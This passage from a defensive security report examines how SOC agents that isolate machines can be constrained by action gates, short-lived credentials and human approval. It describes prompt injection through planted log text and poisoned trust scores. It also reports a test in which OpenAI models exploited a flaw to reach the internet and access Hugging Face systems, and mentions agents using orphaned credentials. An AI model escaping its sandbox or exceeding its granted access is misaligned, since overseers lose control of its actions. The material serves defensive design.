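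Each violation rate covers 15 cases, each run five times, but neither 14% nor 22% of those 75 runs is a whole number. Both figures would fit if Addington had divided by all 250 runs. The unguarded agent's violation rates would then be nearly half in the harmless cases and almost three-quarters in the hostile ones, which would agree better with the eight successful injections. The zero rates are also uncertain, because repeating a case five times adds little new information. If the 15 cases were a random sample, a true violation rate as high as 18% could still produce no violations in any of them.

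Addington says the experiments tested only the plan-level stage, the second of the three. They therefore produced no results for the budgets or the reachability rule, the parts of Agent-Lock that deal with combined damage.

### What the Tier 0 proof covers

Addington also offers a proof that Agent-Lock will not disrupt a Tier 0 asset. The central rule is short:

block the action if it is disruptive and its target is in Tier 0

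Disruptive actions include isolating or shutting down a machine, revoking a user and changing access permissions. The proof assumes that Tier 0 labels are correct and that unknown machines count as Tier 0. It also assumes that the tools do what the gate approved, with no side effects missing from the gate's model. Finally, it assumes that an attacker can alter at most one of the log records behind a decision, and can't alter Agent-Lock's code or the asset registry.

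A false log may lead the agent to propose isolating a domain controller. The gate still blocks the request, because its decision depends only on the action and the target's label, and the log cannot change either.

The reasoning is sound, and in one respect it is stronger than Addington claims. The rule doesn't use the logs, so it would hold even if the attacker had altered all of them. The argument depends almost entirely on correct labels and doesn't need the limit of one record. A label is useful only if the gate looks up the right machine, and Addington's sample request identifies its target by network address, which is less reliable than a permanent ID. The prototype copies the inventory once an hour and may keep a tier in memory for another hour, so a new label could take almost two hours to reach the gate.

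The proof also covers only direct targets. If one of the manufacturer's domain controllers is a virtual machine on a Tier 1 host, isolating the host takes the controller offline without triggering the Tier 0 rule. The same is true of a network switch that connects both controllers to everything else. Preventing this kind of harm depends on the separate reachability rule, which needs a complete map of dependencies and wasn't tested in the experiments.

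The trust scores have a weakness of their own. After each incident, Agent-Lock updates the score of every source it relied on:

new trust = (1 − rate) × old trust + rate × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad. With a rate of 0.1, one bad outcome lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81. Addington shows that bad outcomes can only shrink the set of actions the gate allows, and that no score can affect the Tier 0 rule. But good outcomes enlarge that set for other machines. A source that starts at 0.5 would pass a threshold of 0.8 after nine good outcomes in a row. An attacker who controls that source could supply nine true reports about unimportant laptops, then a false one about the payroll server.

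Addington's sample code also reads the name of the evidence source from the agent's own request, so a hijacked agent could claim that its evidence came from the company's most trusted source. A production gate would have to fetch the cited record and determine its source independently.

### A closed list of commands

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses an intent from a closed list and supplies an argument, such as the address to block, but never writes a command. The agent can choose to block an address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template that the central server holds.

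The server runs three checks before sending a command. It first checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right format, such as that of an address. It then inserts the argument into a fixed template for the machine's operating system and scans the finished command for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who fools the agent can influence which action it picks and the target, but can't make it invent a new command. Isolating a host isn't on the list, so the manufacturer would have to add it, with its own template and rules.

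The researchers placed a filter in front of the agent, built from NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening what goes into and comes out of a language model. They tested it on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the adversarial texts. Adding the filter raised detection to 94.5%, with one false alarm among the ordinary lines. Median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a text that passes requires three model calls in sequence. Using a small model to decide which requests needed the full filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0%.

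The 94.5% figure is a doubtful guide to attacks on a SOC agent. The researchers took all 200 texts from published collections of general requests for harmful content and placed them inside log entries. An attacker who wants the payroll server offline would write something much more ordinary. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each text had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of 20 different texts did. The filter is also a language model, and *Ring-0 by Default* warns that a model acting as a monitor still reads the text it is supposed to judge.

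Koutidis and colleagues also ran the agent against 54 staged alerts from three simulated attacks. It proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one case, it correctly chose to kill a process but named something else as the target. The argument check would have rejected that command because the target had the wrong form. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling the user whose account was stolen. All 41 actions required manual approval, and none ran.

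The researchers conclude that the closed list and the argument check contained both kinds of error. This is true of the badly formed target, but the four wrong choices were valid commands that would have passed every check. In this test they would have done little harm beyond leaving the stolen account active. But the address check tests only whether an address is written correctly, so it would accept the payroll server's address as well as the attacker's. Similarly, if the agent had given the number of a different running process, the command would have been valid and would have stopped the wrong program.

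### What each design leaves to rules and records

| Design | What it guarantees if it works as built | What it leaves to rules and records | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCpilot | Each plan obeys the written rules before an analyst reads it | Which actions need approval, and whether anyone recorded the approval | 800 plans for 200 real incidents, approval rules only |
| Agent-Lock | No disruptive action aimed directly at a machine labelled Tier 0 | Tier labels, the map of dependencies and trust in evidence | 50 synthetic cases, plan-level stage only |
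| Constrained-action system | No command outside the fixed templates | Whether the action is appropriate and the target is right | 1,200 texts for the filter, 54 staged alerts for the agent |

A company could use all of these guarantees together. The manufacturer's agent might choose from a closed list, submit its choice to a gate that reads the inventory, and have a verifier check the order of a longer plan. Each layer would stop mistakes that the others let through. For example, a closed list prevents improvised commands that the tier rules don't cover, while the tier rules catch a well-formed command aimed at a domain controller.

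These checks do not protect against an error in a record they all rely on. For example, the address recorded for the payroll server is outdated and now belongs to the plant control workstation. SOCpilot's rules don't require approval to block that address. The address is correctly written, so it passes the constrained-action system's check. Agent-Lock looks it up and finds a Tier 1 server, so the Tier 0 rule doesn't apply. Trustworthy evidence of an attack on the payroll server would also count in favour of the request. If nobody notices the mismatch, the workstation is blocked and the plant stops.

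### Testing the rules themselves

A company needs a way to find the rules it forgot to write. Jing's gate gave the right answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test set, but a gate can pass a fixed test because its author wrote the rules with those cases in mind. Jing therefore introduced 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, to see whether the tests would detect them. They caught 46. Three of the four missed faults exposed gaps in coverage. One of these showed that the gate's list of privileged programs omitted a standard Linux command for switching to another user's account.

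Jing also found that two programs interpreted one field in the request form differently, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which program had sent it. The 313 inherited test cases had missed this. The work is one researcher's test of their own gate, and it concerns commands on a single Linux machine rather than containment across a network, but the method would transfer easily. The manufacturer could move the domain controllers to Tier 2 in a copy of its rules and run its usual tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks which tier the domain controllers are in.

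Turning a written policy into rules for a gate introduces new errors. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model make the first translation, and warn that it may drop a clause or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. For example, the translation could drop the plant workstation's column from the manufacturer's table, and the gate would then apply its default, whatever that was.

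Addington advises companies to replay archived requests against new rules before putting the rules into use. For example, a replay can show that a changed budget rule would have let the agent isolate 40 more laptops last month. It can't reveal a dependency that is missing from the inventory, because the replay uses the same inventory.

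## Time-bound privilege: credentials that exist only for the task

The small program that sends approved commands to Defender needs a credential that Defender accepts, such as a key or token. If that credential stays valid for a year, anyone who copies it can isolate machines without going through the gate until it expires.

A standing privilege is a permission that someone holds even when they aren't using it. Time-bound elevation grants a permission for one task, and the permission lapses after a short period. The program would then have no permissions worth stealing for most of the night.

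Standing privilege is common because it is convenient. According to NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but such keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Granting access only when it is needed is not yet universal.

### One elevation, step by step

At 02:12 the agent decides to isolate the laptop where the attack began. The decision table allows this without approval, for four hours.

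1. The agent identifies itself to the gate. It has its own entry in the company's directory and its own key, so the gate can distinguish its requests from those of an analyst or another agent.
2. It asks to isolate one laptop, giving the permanent device ID.
3. The gate checks the request against the original alert, the laptop's tier and the action budget.
4. If the request passes, a credential service issues a credential that permits the isolation of that laptop until 02:27. The service gives it to the program that sends commands, so the agent never sees it.
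5. The program sends the command. The service records which request the credential was for and when the program used it.
6. The credential stops working at 02:27, or earlier if the program gives it up once Defender accepts the order.

OpenAI describes a similar two-stage exchange. A task token records what the agent may do and for whom. The agent's software then exchanges that token for a narrower credential that covers one resource and one action. The company can refuse when the task begins and again before anything reaches Defender.

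The fourth step may be the hardest to build. If Defender's permission to isolate covers every machine, the service can't restrict the credential to one laptop. The program that sends the commands then has to check each one against the gate's approval, and a stolen credential is as dangerous as a standing one until it expires.

The credential must also expire when the 15 minutes end. If the company grants a permission for 15 minutes but the program receives one of Microsoft's one-hour access tokens, the token may keep working for another 45 minutes.

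Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST suggests protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which require the sender to prove that it has a matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent's permissions depend on whether it acts under its own identity or for a user. At 02:10, nobody has asked the agent to do anything, so it acts under its own identity. Microsoft gives monitoring network logs for security operations as an example of such work. If a day-shift analyst asks it to isolate a laptop, the agent can act for the analyst instead.

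In Microsoft's version, the analyst signs in, and the agent's software exchanges the analyst's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the analyst's delegated permissions. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, Entra ID checks both the agent's token and the analyst's before it issues the new one. Microsoft says the agent can then reach only what the analyst is authorised to use and has consented to share.

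Giving the agent a credential that exists only for the task differs from giving it the analyst's password, a practice NIST says has quickly become common. A shared password has the same flaw as a shared service account, because no one can tell from the log whether the agent or the analyst isolated a laptop.

An agent can gain power by acting for a user. A senior administrator may have authority over the domain controllers, and planted text could lead an agent working for that administrator to misuse that authority, which is the confused deputy problem again. The gate should therefore allow only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take. If an analyst approves the agent's own request to isolate the payroll server, the log should name the agent as requester and the analyst as approver.

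Microsoft's directory lets administrators give agents group memberships, directory roles and permission to call other programs, though it restricts which roles an agent can hold. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, granting these directly bypasses approval and creates standing privilege, which lasts indefinitely. Microsoft's alternative is the access package, which bundles permissions with an approval process, an expiry policy and separation-of-duties checks.

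An access package assigns a permission, whereas the elevation at 02:12 covers a single action. If the manufacturer used a 30-day package to give its agent permission to isolate machines, the agent would have a standing privilege for 30 days. The package helps the manufacturer control which agents may make requests, but the gate still has to check each request.

### Ten hours instead of 730

Suppose an agent needs elevated privileges 40 times a month, for 15 minutes each time. If its credentials exist only during those periods, they exist for 10 hours a month. A standing credential exists for the whole month, about 730 hours, which is 73 times as long.

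The number of machines each credential covers makes an even larger difference. Multiplying machines by hours gives a rough measure of both:

| Credential | Hours a month | Laptops covered at any time | Laptop-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, all laptops | 730 | 2,000 | 1,460,000 |
| 15 minutes, all laptops | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 15 minutes, one laptop | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Giving a credential a short lifetime is weak protection on its own because software works quickly. A program that sent one command a second could isolate 900 laptops in 15 minutes.

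The 10-hour figure matters most for a thief who finds a credential in an old log and tries it later. A thief who stays on the machine that runs the sending program can wait for the next credential, which arrives about every 18 hours at 40 elevations a month.

A hijacked agent can request a credential instead of stealing one. If the service grants every well-formed request, the agent can get a credential at any minute of the month, and the exposure is effectively 730 hours again. Shorter exposure helps against a hijacked agent only if the service makes an independent check or the credential has a narrow scope. The check might require an EDR alert, which the agent can't create, on that particular laptop. With a narrow scope, each deception affects only one laptop, although the agent could request credentials for all 2,000 in turn if no action budget stopped it.

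The calculation also holds only if no other credential works. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, and one forgotten permanent key in a script would restore the full 730 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, so the test is a poor guide to how often a SOC agent would do this, but it is still a good reason to delete old keys rather than rely on the agent to ignore them.

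### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including CISA and the US National Security Agency.

The agencies want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key missing from it, and regularly compare it with the agents running.

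The guidance recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and limiting permissions to the resources, operations and timeframes the job needs. Before each privileged call, the agent should prove its identity again and a central service should check its authorisation. Otherwise an attacker may exploit an old "allow" decision. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on cached permissions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. Similarly, the manufacturer's gate should not let an approval from 02:12 authorise another isolation at 02:25.

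Agents must not change their own privileges, and anything they delegate to other agents needs approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need human approval. The agencies say that organisations must not leave this decision to the agent, and that high-impact actions, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, need approval beforehand. Their examples don't include isolation, so the manufacturer has to classify it by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

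The guidance accepts approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and adds human approval when they are high. It doesn't specify whether the approving agents need different models or different evidence, so they could all make the same mistake.

The advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is hard to apply in a SOC. Isolating one laptop for four hours might count as low-risk, but isolating the payroll server surely doesn't, and the agent reads sensitive logs either way. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate was more encouraging about defensive use, saying agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, though it still advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses. Neither document measures how much any of these controls reduces harm.

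NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a laboratory project that would produce a practical guide. Its possible use cases include agents that recommend or take security actions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for a task, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions.

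The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference programme entry. NIST has released a summary of the comments, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST has yet to publish the guide, but companies deploying agents now can use existing identity standards.

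### After the credential lapses

The credential for the laptop expires at 02:27, but the laptop stays isolated until 06:12. Ending a permission does not reverse what someone did with it, and it may not stop work already under way. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review any lasting effects when a task ends and its temporary authority expires.

Analysts on shift should be able to release an isolated machine without waiting for a new grant. If only the agent's credential allowed the release, nobody could release the laptop after 02:27.

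The scheduler that ends isolations automatically also needs permission to release the laptop at 06:12. At 02:12, the credential service could give it a second credential that works until 07:12 and can only release this laptop. Anyone who stole that credential could reconnect one infected laptop early, but could not isolate anything.

Some actions create access that lasts after the agent's credential expires. An agent that has permission for 15 minutes to create accounts could create an administrator account that works for years. The attackers who breached Stryker reportedly used a stolen account to create a more powerful one. The gate should send a person any request that grants permissions, however briefly the agent's own access is elevated.

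### Long incidents and repeated renewals

An incident can last for days, but a grant only has to cover one action. If the agent needs to isolate another laptop at 05:00, it makes a new request, and the gate checks that request against the evidence available then.

A credential can expire before an action with several steps is finished. Disabling a stolen account, for example, may require changes in two directories. If the credential expires after the first change, the attacker may still be able to sign in through the second directory while the incident record shows the account as disabled. The credential should last long enough for the whole sequence, and the action should not begin if too little time remains.

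Automatic renewal can turn a short grant into a standing one, because an agent that renews a 15-minute credential each time it expires never loses access. The service should treat each renewal as a new request that needs current evidence. It should also cap total access time at, say, one hour, after which a person decides whether to continue. Asking a person every 15 minutes could weaken the check, since NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to approve them without thinking.

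### When the identity service fails

An attacker who controls the service that issues credentials can keep issuing new ones as the old ones expire. In Microsoft's design, a parent record called a blueprint holds the credentials for the agent identities under it, while each identity holds its own permissions. A stolen blueprint credential may therefore affect all of those agents, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). The manufacturer should put the agent that isolates machines and the agents that only summarise alerts under separate blueprints.

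The joint guidance recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. If the gate signs each approval with a key that the identity service doesn't hold, the sending program can reject a command backed only by a forged credential. But the attacker may be able to send the command straight to Defender, which doesn't check the gate's signature. The manufacturer could at least detect this by checking Defender's record of isolations against the gate's log for any isolation without a matching approval.

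If the identity service is offline, nobody can get a new credential. The agent could cause this by isolating the server that runs the service. Staff would then need a credential to release the server, but only that server could issue one. A standing credential might have let them release it, so time-bound elevation introduces a new risk. The reachability rule should protect the identity service and everything it depends on.

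The guidance advises agents to stop and escalate to a person when uncertain, and the same default makes sense when the service fails. But the agent then also stops containing the attack, so an attacker who can take the service offline gains time.

### Emergency accounts

Staff therefore need a way in that doesn't depend on the usual service. An emergency account is an administrator account kept for this purpose. It has standing privilege, and staff store its password or hardware key offline. The joint guidance doesn't discuss these accounts, and a company that applied its advice on long-lived secrets to every account would remove its last way in.

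The manufacturer should reserve the account for people. No agent should be able to read the password, so it should stay out of any document store that an agent can search. Every sign-in should raise an alarm, and staff should change the password after each use. The account needs enough permission to release isolated machines and repair the identity service. Keeping two such accounts in different places guards against losing one.

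The company should test the arrangement during a planned exercise by making the usual identity service unavailable and asking the night shift to release an isolated test laptop. If Defender's console accepts only sign-ins through Entra ID, for example, an emergency account in the same directory won't help while Entra ID is down. Staff also can't save Defender's release scripts in advance, because the scripts expire.

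## Human approval: what a reviewer can and cannot catch

When the agent asks to isolate the payroll server, the manufacturer's gate passes the request to an analyst. The review protects payroll only if the analyst has enough information to recognise a bad request and enough time to refuse it.

### When a person can step in

Under prior approval, the action does not run until a human agrees. A veto period lets the action run after a set delay, say 15 minutes, unless someone cancels it. Under supervised execution, the action runs at once while a human watches and can stop or reverse it. In an audit, someone examines the action afterwards, perhaps the next morning.

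| Form | Harm it can prevent | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Any outage the analyst foresees, even an irreversible one | Whatever the attacker does while the request waits |
| Veto period | The same, if someone reads the request in time | The attacker's work during the delay, and the whole outage if nobody reads the request |
| Supervised execution | The rest of an outage once someone notices it | The start of the outage, and any irreversible loss |
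| Later audit | A repeat of the mistake | All of the original outage |

Wiping a disk needs prior approval because nobody can undo it. Isolating a laptop suits supervised execution because if an analyst spots a mistake after five minutes, the user loses little more than five minutes' work. An audit comes too late to prevent an outage, but it can reveal a pattern, such as a rule that isolates the same healthy machine every Friday.

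Supervised execution also needs a reliable way to halt the agent. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, gives early results from its own poll in *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*. In the poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. After halting a SOC agent, someone must also release the machines it has already isolated, because they stay offline until then.

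### What the request has to show

A message that says only "Isolate payroll server?" leaves the analyst guessing. A usable request at 02:12 might contain this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Full isolation of the payroll server, identified by its permanent ID |
| Evidence and its source | EDR alert on the laptop; sign-in from that laptop, in the payroll server's own log and in a network device's log |
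| Evidence against | Change record: IT staff are transferring payroll data until 04:00 |
| What will stop working | Payroll and the factory time clocks; the next shift clocks in at 06:00 |
| How to undo it | Release from the Defender console, with a script as fallback |
| If nobody answers | The server stays online, its connections to the laptop stay blocked, and the gate pages a second analyst at 02:22 |

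The gate should fill in these entries from the company's records and show the agent's own explanation separately. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites earlier research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. The analyst therefore needs the original records, just as a critic agent does.

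Human reviewers are most useful when they know something that the records lack. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, including a manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. Anyone who knows the backup schedule can reject a request based on that alert in seconds. But if a factory depends on a system and nobody recorded the dependency, the request can't include it, and an analyst who has never worked with the factory will probably approve the request.

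The best recent evidence on what to show reviewers comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen, to judge 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
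|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

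The volunteers came from social media and were not security analysts, so the rates are only a rough guide for a SOC. If the rates did carry over and two of the agent's 40 requests in a night were wrong, analysts would approve on average 1.1 of those two with the short description and about 0.5 with the best screen. With the best screen, they would also refuse 5.4 of the 38 correct requests instead of 3.2, and each refusal could leave an attacker connected.

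Hossain and colleagues focused mainly on requests that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps. In their example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but has built the file from data that the user said must not leave. The manufacturer's SOC has a similar problem, since blocking sign-in traffic to one domain controller is harmless only while the other works. The screen therefore has to show the combined effect of the new action and those already in force. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, though, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

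In a separate test without reviewers, the monitoring software behind the best screen blocked actions automatically, which cut the share of runs in which one agent completed an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is a good reason to use automatic blocking for unsafe actions that rules can describe and reserve human review for the rest.

### If nobody answers

Under the decision table, the agent isolates the laptop immediately for four hours. If it had to ask first and the analyst was away from the desk, a real attacker may keep the laptop until the morning shift unless the agent treats silence as approval. With that default, a false alarm cuts off one user's network access, probably while they are asleep, and the isolation ends automatically. Isolating by default is better for most laptops, though perhaps not for the one the night dispatcher is using.

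A mistake does far more damage on a domain controller, so the agent has to treat an unanswered approval request there as a denial. Otherwise an attacker could stop the plant just by fooling the agent at an hour when nobody replies.

The manufacturer's table rules out fully isolating the controller anyway, and the partial block expires at 06:12. If the first analyst doesn't answer, the gate can page a second analyst and then the on-call engineer, so that someone decides whether to extend the block before it expires.

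Attackers can exploit either default for unanswered approval requests by setting off dozens of alerts elsewhere to keep reviewers busy. If the default is to deny, the request that matters waits in the queue, and if it is to approve, harmful actions run before anyone has read them.

### Forty requests in a night, or thirty at once

Forty requests at six minutes each take 240 minutes, half of one analyst's eight-hour night. None waits if they arrive evenly, one every 12 minutes. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of three minutes. This is manageable if the rest of the analyst's work fits into the other half of the shift.

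During an attack, requests arrive together. If 30 arrive at 02:10 and one analyst spends six minutes on each, the analyst finishes at 05:10, and the average request waits 87 minutes before anyone opens it. With a 15-minute veto period, the analyst would have time to check two requests, and the other 28 would run unchecked. A second analyst would halve the total time to 90 minutes, but clearing the queue in 30 minutes would take six analysts, and few companies have that many on shift at that hour.

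The gate can at least sort the requests so that those where delay is most dangerous come first. It should also recheck the evidence before the analyst opens each request, since a laptop that looked infected at 02:10 may be clean or switched off by 04:30.

Analysts can work faster with a short description of each request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median review with that description took 16 seconds, a pace at which 30 requests would take about eight minutes. But people who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

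Another option is to have a language model filter the queue. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on alerts in a simulated company. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks, which a reviewer would then never see.

The results improved when a fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and limited which of the others the model could close. In three simulated runs under this policy, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four in three new runs. A filter on approval requests would need the same kind of limit, so that no model could discard a request about the payroll server.

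### One click for thirty machines

If all 30 requests belong to one incident, the analyst needs to read the shared evidence only once. At ten minutes for the incident and one minute for each machine, the review would take 40 minutes instead of 180. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach in other agents, including the coding agent Devin, whose users approve a plan instead of every step.

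One click can approve too much. The payroll server might be on line 17 of a list that otherwise contains only laptops. Or the analyst might approve a plan to "isolate every machine the stolen account has used", and the agent then finds three more. The same paper warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

The manufacturer could group requests only when they have the same action, asset tier and evidence, which would put the payroll server on its own screen. Approval should cover a fixed list, so any machine the agent adds later needs a new request. The analyst should be able to remove one laptop without rejecting the other 28. The screen should also show what the group has in common, because 29 laptops may be the whole dispatch office.

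Grouping also means that one mistake in the shared evidence affects every machine on the list, so the analyst should still approve a large group in stages.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Automation bias and approval fatigue can weaken a reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them.

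Most of the recent evidence on fatigue comes from coding and other general-purpose agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. These reports can't show how often approval works, but they suggest that too many uninformative prompts lead people to stop reviewing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed still depend heavily on such prompts.

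A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the manufacturer's gate stopped requiring approval after 50 approvals in a row, the agent might gain freedom because an analyst was tired.

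The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen creates the same problem if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answers. When experts worked in their own field, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When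 the AI's advice was wrong on an easy case, the academy group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI.

Wrong advice from an AI system can lead even experts to abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. That figure probably understates the risk, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

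None of these experiments had security analysts approving containment at night. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-person experiment on how people sort alerts but leaves running it to future work. Analysts are experts doing their own job, which is encouraging, but a short experiment can't show how carefully they will read the fortieth request of the night, or the first wrong one after a month of correct ones.

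### What analysts do and what they say

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts most often asked about commands (31% of questions), typically what a command in a log does. Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, and only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

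Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. This supports including original records in approval requests, but the setting may explain part of the result. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it had little basis for judging an incident. The analysts had also volunteered, and one asked about 600 of the questions. The study did not measure the accuracy of their decisions or how they would respond to an agent that proposes isolating a server.

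Thurner and colleagues interviewed people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and asked more directly about automated response. One analyst said automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was worse than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

The two analysts may have been thinking of different actions. Losing an account for a day inconveniences an office worker, but it causes an outage if a program depends on that account. The analyst who objected works for a managed SOC, which protects other companies' networks, while the one who preferred speed works in-house. A mistake in a customer's network may well be harder to excuse, though two people are too few to show that this explains the difference.

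In almost all interviews, the practitioners rated over-reliance on the model as the most serious risk, and a few admitted that they don't always check its output. One manager predicted that once the tool was working, people would skip a review because that was easier, and would keep skipping until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. The practitioners' explanations for over-reliance included time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and persuasive wrong answers.

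Many also wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for detection because missing an attack is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But each extra false alarm that leads to a containment request takes another six minutes of the reviewer's night, so this preference could worsen the fatigue that the same people fear.

These are opinions, mostly from Western Europe, and the interviewers themselves raised over-reliance as one of five risks to rate. The study is good evidence of what worries practitioners, but it doesn't show how often they approve a wrong action.

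### SENTINEL-RL's three tiers

*SENTINEL-RL* proposes a middle course in which the amount of human involvement depends on the action. Its tiers classify actions, unlike the asset tiers in the manufacturer's table.

- **Tier 1:** the system reads logs and queries security tools by itself.
- **Tier 2:** it carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a critic agent has checked the reasoning behind it.
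- **Tier 3:** it disconnects a host or shuts down part of the network only after an analyst clicks to approve.

The principle is sound, but the boundaries are less clear than they look. The paper classes disconnecting a host as irreversible, although an analyst can usually reconnect it. One of the paper's tables also requires human approval for every configuration change, which seems to rule out automatic containment in Tier 2.

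The researchers tested how fast the system loads login records and raises alerts, and how well it detects attacks. On eight days of previously unseen data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the events the system flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks present. The median time from the first warning to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds.

According to the abstract, the 6.3 seconds include human approval, but the published breakdown has no human step and ends when the language model finishes its explanation. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 33 seconds to judge a well-presented request, so human review would probably account for most of the delay even when there are few alerts.

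The researchers also didn't test the tiers themselves. The trained part of the system chooses among five options, and none is a containment action. Four look up information and one ends the investigation with a verdict. The researchers timed the critic's check at 0.07 seconds, but they didn't measure how often it stops a wrong proposal or whether analysts refuse the requests they should.

### How much should need approval

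Both sides of the argument over human approval came up at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2026. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports calls for human oversight of high-risk actions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

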